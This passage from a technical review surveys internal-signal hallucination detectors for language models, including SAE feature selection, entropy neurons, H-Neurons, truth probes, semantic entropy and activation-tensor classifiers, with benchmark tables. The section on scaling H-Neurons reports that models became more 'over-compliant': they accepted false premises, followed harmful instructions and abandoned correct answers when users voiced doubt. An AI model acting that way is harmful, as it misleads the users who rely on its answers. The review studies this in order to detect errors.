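Searching through tens of thousands of features will turn up some that match the labels by chance. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would pass, on average, about 1,300 of 131,072 unrelated features, more than the 1,000 that RAGLens keeps. Chance matches have little effect on the reported accuracy, because the researchers measure it on answers they didn't use to select features. They are a bigger problem for the explanations, since a person may see a plausible description of a feature that is unrelated to hallucination.

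Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits such errors with knockoffs, a method from statistics. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the labels beyond what the real features already carry. A logistic regression then receives the real features and the copies together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight of its copy, the comparison is

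$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by a given margin is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones win by that margin. To keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, the method uses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

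Enkhbayar tested this on classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, using a small model, Pythia-70M. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed. The threshold allows at most 11 features to have scored below their copies by the same margin.

Applying the method to hallucination would be harder. The method needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar first cut the autoencoder's 32,768 features to 512, and a feature for a rare kind of error could easily be among those discarded. The guarantee depends on modelling the features' distribution correctly. Enkhbayar treats them as normally distributed, although many SAE features are zero on most inputs. Knockoffs guard only against chance correlations, so a feature that tracks answer length would still be selected if hallucinated answers really are longer.

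### Split concepts and the need for an autoencoder

An autoencoder may divide one concept among several features. Among the features that RAGLens selected for Llama-3.1-8B, one is labeled "unsupported numeric/time specifics" and another "precise numeric spans that aren't grounded in the retrieved passages". If the two are active on different invented numbers, monitoring only one will miss some errors. If they are usually active together, the additive model divides credit between them in a partly arbitrary way. Splitting also makes knockoffs less sensitive. The method tests what a feature adds to all the others, so two near-duplicates can both fail even though each is informative.

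The division may not be stable. Che and Li cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features when training starts from different random values. A label for a feature in one autoencoder may therefore not describe any feature in another.

All these detectors also need an autoencoder for the model whose hidden states they read. Xiong and colleagues found public ones for four of their seven models and had to train the others. RAGLens can also check an answer that another model wrote, but its features then reflect the model that processes the answer. A feature for unfamiliar names, for example, would show which names are unfamiliar to that model, not to the one that wrote the answer.

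## Individual neurons that track confidence and hallucination

A detector can read a model's neurons without an autoencoder, but single neurons are often polysemantic. The two groups that have attracted the most attention are entropy neurons, which change a model's confidence almost regardless of what it is about to write, and H-Neurons, a small set whose activity predicts false answers.

### How entropy neurons lower confidence

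Just before its last step, a transformer rescales the hidden state. In the version called layer normalisation, it subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)}$$

(This leaves out some learned constants.) The last matrix then converts the result into a score for every token. A neuron can change the probabilities by raising the scores of particular tokens or by making the hidden state larger, which increases the divisor and shrinks all the scores.

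Suppose "approved" has a score of 2, "rejected" has a score of 0, and there are no other candidates. Their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. If a neuron doubles the divisor, the scores become 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. "Approved" is still more likely, but the model has less confidence in it.

To do this without favouring any token, a neuron has to write in a direction that the last matrix almost ignores. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found about a dozen such directions in GPT-2 Small, whose hidden state has 768 entries. They searched its last layer for neurons with a long output vector $w$ and a low value of

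$$\text{LogitVar} = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the last matrix uses to score token $t$. A low variance means that the neuron shifts all the scores by roughly the same amount, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

The researchers then fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. They did this once with the divisor free to change and once with it held constant. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect, and sometimes nearly all of it. This is strong evidence that these neurons work through the rescaling. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in five model families, including Llama-2-7B.

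The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge. It makes correct predictions slightly worse, but it reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong. It was active, for example, when the model read "Mes" and wrongly expected "otherapy" to follow. But it is also active on repeated text, where the model is usually right, so high activity is not a reliable sign of an error. When the researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens and capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first reading, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

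Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism another way by replacing LayerNorm's divisor in GPT-2 Medium with a constant and briefly retraining the model to adapt. If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should do nothing in the altered model, and fixing the three strongest ones at their averages indeed had no effect. The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original. Disabling the entropy neurons may explain only part of this, since Baroni and colleagues suspect that removing the rescaling also disrupted other components.

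*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after chat training, and concluded that they cannot explain why this training changes a model's confidence. That conclusion may be too strong, because the same neuron can become more or less active when earlier layers change.

### Entropy neurons and detection

No published detector seems to use the activity of entropy neurons as input, perhaps partly because their effect already appears in the output probabilities, which can be read without access to the model's internals. Their activity could still help show why a prediction is uncertain. A model might spread its probability because it lacks a fact, or because entropy neurons are lowering its confidence while it copies a correct answer from a document.

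Some evidence suggests that these neurons limit copying from the prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models a false statement followed by the same sentence with its ending missing, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally answered "English", but it answered "Japanese" when the researchers fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average values. Only 0.4% of Phi-1.5's answers from memory changed to the answer in the text, compared with 0.2% when the researchers fixed random neurons. Of the answers that had matched neither memory nor the text, 2.5% changed to the one in the text, compared with 0.3% for random neurons.

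*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest thing to a detector based on entropy neurons. The method tries to correct for these neurons' effect on output confidence when a model answers from documents. It relies on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it, which helps the model continue a copied phrase. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that these heads make the model more confident in a copied answer but also activate entropy neurons, which make it less confident. A correct answer can then look uncertain and be wrongly flagged as a hallucination.

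Their method measures whether the induction heads are copying. A head that copies moves its attention from token to token, while an idle head tends to keep it on an attention sink. For each of the chosen heads, the method finds the token that receives the highest average weight while the model writes the answer. This weight is the sink rate, and the hallucination score is

$$\text{score} = \text{sink rate} \times \text{entropy}$$

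with each factor combined over heads or tokens. An answer with an entropy of 1.2 and a sink rate of 0.3 scores 0.36. One with an entropy of 0.8 and a sink rate of 0.7 scores 0.56, so the method ranks it as more suspicious although the model was more confident in it.

Ablation supports both parts of the explanation. When the researchers ablated the five strongest induction heads, entropy neurons became less active in all three models tested. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the output. But ablating the induction heads raised the output's entropy, so copying still makes the model more confident on balance, and it is unclear how many false alarms the entropy neurons cause. A more direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and check whether entropy then better separates correct answers from hallucinated ones.

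The correction helps most with long answers. On answers to search queries in RAGTruth, it scored an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama-2-7B and 0.73 for Llama-2-13B, while the better of two ordinary entropy scores reached 0.65 and 0.62. On XSum summaries, it led by 0.01 to 0.05, and on CoQA's short answers it was within 0.01 of average entropy for five of six models. The sink rate, an attention measure, detects hallucinations by itself with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73, so these gains don't show that entropy neurons matter for detection.

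*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports "value neurons" that predict whether a model will solve a problem. A "neuron" here is one entry of the hidden state, so the detector is a plain probe with most of its inputs removed. A probe that kept fewer than 1% of the entries predicted success on maths problems about as well as the full one. Zeroing the top 1% of these entries in one layer of a reasoning version of Qwen-2.5-7B cut its accuracy on maths from 75.2% to 1.2%, while zeroing random entries left it at 74.4%. The researchers warn that the chosen entries may overlap with those that have unusually large values, and removing such entries could damage a model whatever they represent. Zeroing value neurons in another layer had little effect on factual recall, so their relevance to closed-book hallucination is uncertain.

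### Scoring and selecting H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for neurons linked directly to false answers. They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, without refusing. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contained the answer, so that phrases such as "The answer is" would not dilute the signal.

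A neuron's activation alone does not show how much it matters, because its output vector may be short. Gao and colleagues therefore measure its share of the feed-forward block's output:

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\, w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

Here $z_{j,t}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at token $t$, $w_j$ is its output vector, and $h_t$ is the output of the whole block. A neuron with activation 0.5 and an output vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 1. If the block's output has length 20, the neuron scores 0.05. The scores in a block need not sum to 1, because contributions in opposite directions cancel.

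For each response, the researchers average these scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. Only the averages from the answer tokens of false answers count as positive examples. Correct answers and all the surrounding words count as negative ones, which discourages the classifier from choosing neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or writes a sentence. The classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty on the size of its weights:

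$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons that keep positive weights are the H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the H-Neurons suppressed. This favours neurons whose suppression removes little of the model's knowledge.

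### Accuracy compared with random neurons

The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent, with results for an equal number of random neurons in brackets. All the classifiers were trained on TriviaQA. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name.

| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Invented entities |
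|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
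| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

H-Neurons did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually by 10 to 20 percentage points. This is impressive for such small sets of neurons. The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B used roughly nine of the model's approximately 459,000 neurons.

The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where H-Neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%. The lower score suggests that the H-Neuron signal was slightly reversed on this test. An unsuitable threshold probably doesn't fully explain the result, because a classifier that gave every response the same label would still score 50% if correct and hallucinated responses were equally common, as in the other tests.

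The high scores in the same column also need careful interpretation. The right response to a question about a made-up medicine is presumably that the model doesn't know of it, so a classifier could score well just by distinguishing answers from refusals, which is easier than distinguishing true answers from false ones. With Mistral-7B, even a classifier using random neurons scored 80.9%.

Gao and colleagues' comparison with random neurons shows that selection helps, but random neurons are a weak baseline, and H-Neurons were not tested against a plain probe or output confidence. Selection also seems to matter less as the number of neurons grows. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) ranked neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered, and trained classifiers on the best ones. These classifiers performed about as well as probes on internal representations, but larger random sets of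 neurons were also competitive. The paper concludes that the signal is spread over many neurons, and *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) concludes the same for medical models.

### Scaling the neurons

To find out what H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was answering. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged, and 3 triples their activations. The researchers expected the neurons to promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want even when that means saying something untrue.

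Higher factors generally made the models more compliant. They more often accepted a false premise, for example by describing cats' feathers, or adopted false claims from a misleading passage, such as one about Marie Curie. They were also more likely to follow harmful instructions and to abandon a correct answer when the user expressed doubt. On average, compliance rose by about 3.0 percentage points for each unit of the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 points in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady. As the factor increased, Gemma-3-4B gave in to doubtful users more often at first, then less often.

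These results suggest that H-Neurons influence behaviour, but they don't establish a specific link to compliance. Gao and colleagues don't report the same experiment with random neurons, and tripling the activity of any set of neurons might make a model less careful. The link to hallucination is also less clear for the misleading passages, because an answer that follows a false source is not a contextual hallucination. If H-Neurons make a model rely on supplied text, suppressing them could increase contextual hallucination in a system that answers from reliable documents. Gao and colleagues say that simple suppression or amplification is not enough for effective control.

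H-Neurons appear to predate chat training. Classifiers trained on the chat models also detected false answers in the corresponding base models, well above chance in all six. In most models, chat training changed the weights of H-Neurons less than those of typical neurons.

### A replication in five steps

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They checked whether the chosen neurons have close correlates, whether the choice changes with resampled data, a different penalty or a different dataset, and whether suppressing the chosen neurons has more effect than suppressing random ones.

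Detection still worked with only four to nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons. Its classifiers had AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on Natural Questions, and MedGemma's scores were slightly lower on all three. Cavus and colleagues say that their results on the first two datasets exceed the original ones, but they compare an AUROC's distance from 0.5 with a difference in accuracy between two classifiers, which is a different quantity. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they count refusals as incorrect. A question that the model always declines to answer therefore goes into the hallucinated group, so some of the detected "hallucinations" may be refusals.

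The evidence that these particular neurons are special is much weaker. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7, in either direction, with at least one neuron the classifier left out. The selection also changed when the researchers drew new training samples from the same data. They measured this change with Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in either set. Two sets of eight neurons that share five have a similarity of 5/11, or about 0.45.

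| Dataset | Neurons | With a close correlate | Similarity between resamples | Also chosen with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Natural Questions | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The TriviaQA row comes from a second run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) changed only the random seed and found an average similarity of 0.47 across five other models. Their classifiers also transferred poorly to other subject areas.

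The neuron sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had one, and those for BioASQ and Natural Questions had none. Random selection would produce far fewer than four shared neurons, so the sets are not entirely specific to one dataset. One neuron in layer 16 was also selected in MedGemma on BioASQ. Although the sets overlapped little, a classifier trained on one dataset always scored above chance on the other two, even between BioASQ and Natural Questions, which shared no neurons. This may be because different neurons carry much the same information.

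### Why sparse regression picks arbitrary neurons

The penalty in the regression explains much of this instability. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same value and the best prediction needs a total weight of 2. The regression can give all the weight to A, give it all to B, or split it evenly. All three options give the same predictions and the same penalty ($|2| + |0| = |1| + |1| = 2$), so the method doesn't favour any of them.

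Real neurons are rarely identical, so small chance differences in the data determine which one gets the weight. If A fits the training sample slightly better, it receives nearly all the weight. B's weight stays at zero because B then adds too little accuracy to offset the penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of weight. A new sample may favour B instead, so Cavus and colleagues also tried a penalty on squared weights. For a total weight of 2, this penalty is $2^2 = 4$ if one neuron gets all of it and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ if the two share it equally, so the regression keeps both.

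This also helps explain why the two penalties select such different neurons. If 50 neurons carry the same signal, the squared penalty gives each about a fiftieth of the weight, and none may rank among the top ten. The low overlap is therefore largely another result of correlation, not independent evidence against H-Neurons.

Arbitrary selection does little harm to a detector, since A and B work equally well. It matters more to anyone who wants to explain a warning by pointing to particular neurons, or to prevent errors by switching those neurons off. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) applies the same contribution score to invented references and adds a second selection stage, intended to produce a small, stable set of neurons for each part of a citation.

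### Suppression and lost accuracy

Cavus and colleagues also switched off the H-Neurons in Gemma while it answered TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.472, compared with 0.482 when they switched off the same number of random neurons in the same layers.

This result only weakly supports the paper's claim to have confirmed that H-Neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. Suppressing random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 percentage points, and the remaining point is five questions out of 500. The reported significance test compares H-Neuron suppression with the unaltered model, so it does not show that H-Neurons have a larger effect than random ones. For MedGemma on BioASQ, suppressing H-Neurons lowered accuracy from 0.486 to 0.477, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 0.504.

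The fall in accuracy is also odd. If H-Neurons drive false answers, switching them off should turn some of those answers into correct ones, which would raise accuracy, or into refusals, which would leave it unchanged because refusals also count as incorrect. A fall means the model lost more correct answers than it gained.

The over-compliance hypothesis may explain why suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy. If they encourage the model to answer, suppressing them could make it decline questions it would have answered correctly. Counting refusals separately from false answers would test this. A useful intervention should remove many more false answers than correct ones. Alternatively, the intervention may damage the model. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, to 0.490 for Gemma and 0.467 for MedGemma, which fits general damage somewhat better. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge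 that they did not test the models' general abilities after the intervention.

The small effect does not rule out a causal role for a larger group of neurons. Switching off nine neurons leaves others with closely correlated activity switched on, and these may influence the answer in much the same way. Cavus and colleagues also chose their neurons using a fixed penalty, whereas in the original experiment Gao and colleagues tuned the penalty partly to preserve accuracy on TriviaQA when the chosen neurons were suppressed. The sets chosen by Cavus and colleagues may therefore include neurons that the model needs for correct answers.

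## The case for plain probes and output confidence

Selected heads, SAE features and H-Neurons all leave out most of what a model computes. Supporters of plain probes regard this as a needless loss. A classifier that reads a whole hidden state can use any signal in it, including signals that no theory predicts, so choosing inputs by theory can only discard information. Let $h$ be a hidden state, $\varphi(h)$ anything computed from it, such as its SAE features, and $Y$ whether the answer is hallucinated. Then

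$$I(\varphi(h);\,Y) \le I(h;\,Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The case for output confidence is similar. The probabilities come at the end of the whole computation, so they may already summarise much of what the model knows.

The inequality does not apply to attention weights, because they cannot be computed from a single hidden state. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that a network trained on attention alone was better than probes on hidden states at identifying contextual hallucinations.

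The inequality also describes the best possible classifier, while a real one has to learn from examples. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs and only 400 examples can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, unless training constrains it. With so few labels, a good theory helps by ruling out coincidental patterns in advance. Changing the task causes a different problem, because a signal that was useful in training may disappear or reverse.

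### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some record of whether a sentence is true to predict what follows. For example, a correction is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true sentence.

SAPLMA tests whether a language model's hidden state contains a record of whether a statement is true. It gives the hidden state at the end of the statement to a small neural network, which classifies the statement as true or false. The researchers built a set of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, most of them drawn from tables of facts. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing the 1 with 34, a value from another row. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

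Half of the statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With the best layer, SAPLMA averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. The same network scored only 54% when given the output of BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests that the wording alone revealed little about whether a statement was true. SAPLMA did less well on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7B, with an AUROC of 0.76 at best. That test is closer to hallucination detection, since researchers had composed or collected the other statements.

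Azaria and Mitchell also showed why the raw probability of a sentence is a poor guide to its truth. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first sentence is shorter and more familiar. SAPLMA gave the first sentence a truth score of 0.03 and the second a score of 0.62.

### Semantic entropy

Averaging over tokens reduces the effect of length, but a model may still be unsure only about how to phrase an answer. To address this, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group sampled answers by meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Two answers belong to the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question.

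Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six answers name KRAS G12C, which is correct, in various wordings. Three name KRAS G12D, and one names another protein. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in cluster $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, however different their wording, and 2.30 if they all differed in meaning. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on closed models. A second version weights the answers by their probabilities and performs about as well.

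Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a plain probe. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. But they gave it only 400 training examples per dataset, so the comparison is a weak test of what a probe can do.

The same caution applies to *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), which used 500 TriviaQA questions and so trained each probe on about 400. Output confidence beat the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.10 in the paper's results table, but its text gives a largest gap of 0.157. Roy and colleagues see timing as the main advantage of probes, since a probe can read the hidden state before the model writes its first word.

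Like EigenScore, semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time. It also depends on how the answers are clustered. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method put them in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer.

Generating ten samples takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained a linear probe to predict from one hidden state whether the semantic entropy would be high or low. Training still requires sampling, but it needs no correct answers, so labels are much easier to obtain. On familiar tasks, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness. On tasks left out of training, their average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of the correctness probes, depending on the model and answer length, but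 still below that of semantic entropy itself.

Kossen and colleagues tested what the probe was measuring by giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer along with each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it was not trained on questions with passages. This is good evidence that the probe tracks the model's uncertainty, at least in part.

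### Reading the answer tokens

A probe also has to read the right token. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the last token carries little information about whether Hartford is correct. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) uses a language model to find the words that state the answer, then trains a linear probe on the last token of those words.

The table compares this with the last token of the whole response. Confidence is the lowest score the model gave any of its tokens, either in the whole response or only in the answer. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes. All figures are AUROCs.

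| Model | Task | Confidence, whole response | Confidence, answer only | Probe, last token | Probe, answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | Winobias | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | Maths | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | Winobias | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
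| Llama-3-8B | Maths | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Choosing which token to read improved the probe in every row, by up to 0.18. It also made confidence a better detector on TriviaQA and maths. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, confidence measured on the answer alone beat a probe on the last token, so reading the wrong token can reverse the ranking of the two methods. However, when Orgad and colleagues applied probes to other tasks, the probes rarely did better than confidence.

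### Invented entities in long text

Most of these experiments use short answers, but people often ask for several paragraphs, which can mix true and false details. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them.

The researchers prompted models for long, detailed responses on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or unsupported. Entities it could not settle counted as unsupported. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

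The linear probe scores each token from its hidden state near the end of the network, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Training requires a high score on at least one token of a wrong phrase and a low score on every token of a correct one, because a single token may carry the error. If "born in 2002" is wrong, for example, the error may be only in the final digits.

A second version adds small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the earlier layers. These change the hidden states, so the method is no longer a plain probe and can change what the model writes. The researchers limited this by penalising changes to the model's output.

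The table gives AUROCs. LongFact contains long factual responses, and HealthBench contains medical ones. The probes were trained on neither HealthBench nor the maths problems. The last column shows the best of perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy.

| Dataset | Model | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Best uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.760 |
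| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.665 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.938 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.842 |
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| Maths | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

On long text, the linear probe leads by about 0.1 to 0.2. This strongly supports plain probes when labels are plentiful, as they were for Obeso and colleagues, who trained on about 25,000 responses. The case is weaker on short answers and maths, where uncertainty scores beat the linear probe for the smaller model. The maths result is also harder to interpret because a solution's score is the highest score among its tokens. As with RAGLens, that maximum tends to rise with length, and longer solutions may be wrong more often.

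*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural networks do better than linear probes at the same kind of token-by-token detection.

Even the LoRA probe makes many mistakes. At a threshold that flags 10% of correct entities, it catches about 72% of the invented ones in Llama-3.3-70B's LongFact responses. If a response contained 80 correct entities and 20 invented ones, it would catch about 14 of the invented ones and wrongly flag 8 of the correct ones. When the researchers used the probe to stop doubtful answers to short questions, they lost about half of the correct answers in exchange for a meaningful reduction in hallucinations. The method can also miss errors that connect real entities wrongly, such as crediting a book to the wrong author.

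The training labels also have to match the task. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text, and training on more short answers did not close the gap.

### Full activation tensors

A plain probe usually reads one layer at one token, which also discards information. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) instead use every layer and every token of the response. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state, a 64-token response gives about 8.4 million numbers. Their detector, ACT-ViT, treats this block like an image, with layers and tokens as height and width. It shrinks the block to a fixed size and passes it to a vision transformer, a network designed to classify pictures. In a later essay, *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out with Deep Learning*, the researchers argue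 that a detector's design should match the structure of the data it reads, which is also a kind of theory, though about the data rather than how errors arise.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) reran ACT-ViT and compared it with their own method, LOTUS, in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*. For nine middle layers, LOTUS records the highest and other extreme values that each hidden-state entry reaches during the response, and how that entry changes between layers. It compresses these to 896 numbers without using labels, then trains a classifier. The table gives AUROCs. "Best without labels" is the best of six methods, including perplexity, semantic entropy and EigenScore.

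| Dataset | Model | Perplexity | Best without labels | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.576 | 0.660 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.854 | 0.878 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.928 | 0.917 |
| TyDiQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.557 | 0.729 | 0.828 | 0.879 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.414 | 0.713 | 0.830 | 0.854 |
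| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.682 | 0.694 | 0.891 | 0.892 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.511 | 0.714 | 0.878 | 0.847 |
| TyDiQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.593 | 0.628 | 0.794 | 0.825 |

The two trained detectors lead by at least 0.099 in every row. ACT-ViT does best on TriviaQA, by far the largest dataset, which fits the idea that a detector with more inputs needs more labels. Sharma and colleagues also compared their compression with a less structured one of the same size. With all the training data, the two were within 0.008 of each other. With 5% to 50% of the data, their version led by up to 0.05 in some settings, but results in others were mixed.

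Perplexity scored 0.511 on TriviaQA for Llama-3.1-8B here, whereas Obeso and colleagues reported 0.902 in the previous experiment. Sharma and colleagues used the base model and scored whole responses, while Obeso and colleagues used the chat version and scored only the words that gave the answer. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of which words to score matters, so a low score for output confidence may partly reflect how researchers measured it.

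### SAE features and ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on SAE features with ordinary methods on more than 100 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to hallucination. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not reliably improve the results. The tests included scarce, unbalanced and partly wrong labels, as well as test data that differed from the training data. SAE features should help most when labels are scarce or the data changes, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features has fewer chances to fit coincidental patterns.

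Dubanowska and colleagues found a similar pattern in hallucination detection. For Llama-2-7B's outputs in RAGTruth, an SAE probe scored 0.711 on question answering and a linear probe scored 0.690. The linear probe led by about 0.02 on both summaries and text written from structured data.

### What a probe may have learned

Researchers who favour mechanism-based detectors reply that a high score does not show what a plain probe detects. The probe's 4,096 weights are unlabelled, and the hidden state contains information about much besides truth. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on one hidden state to recognise prompts that contain structured data, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0. Since most answers to those prompts contain hallucinations, a hallucination probe can score well on RAGTruth by learning the prompt format. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that SAPLMA's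 accuracy fell to chance when they negated the test sentences.

Kossen and colleagues raise the same concern about their own field, suggesting that a probe trained on correctness may learn to recognise subjects on which the model does badly. Their probes also predicted semantic entropy suspiciously well on BioASQ, even from early layers. They attribute this to the dataset's many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy.

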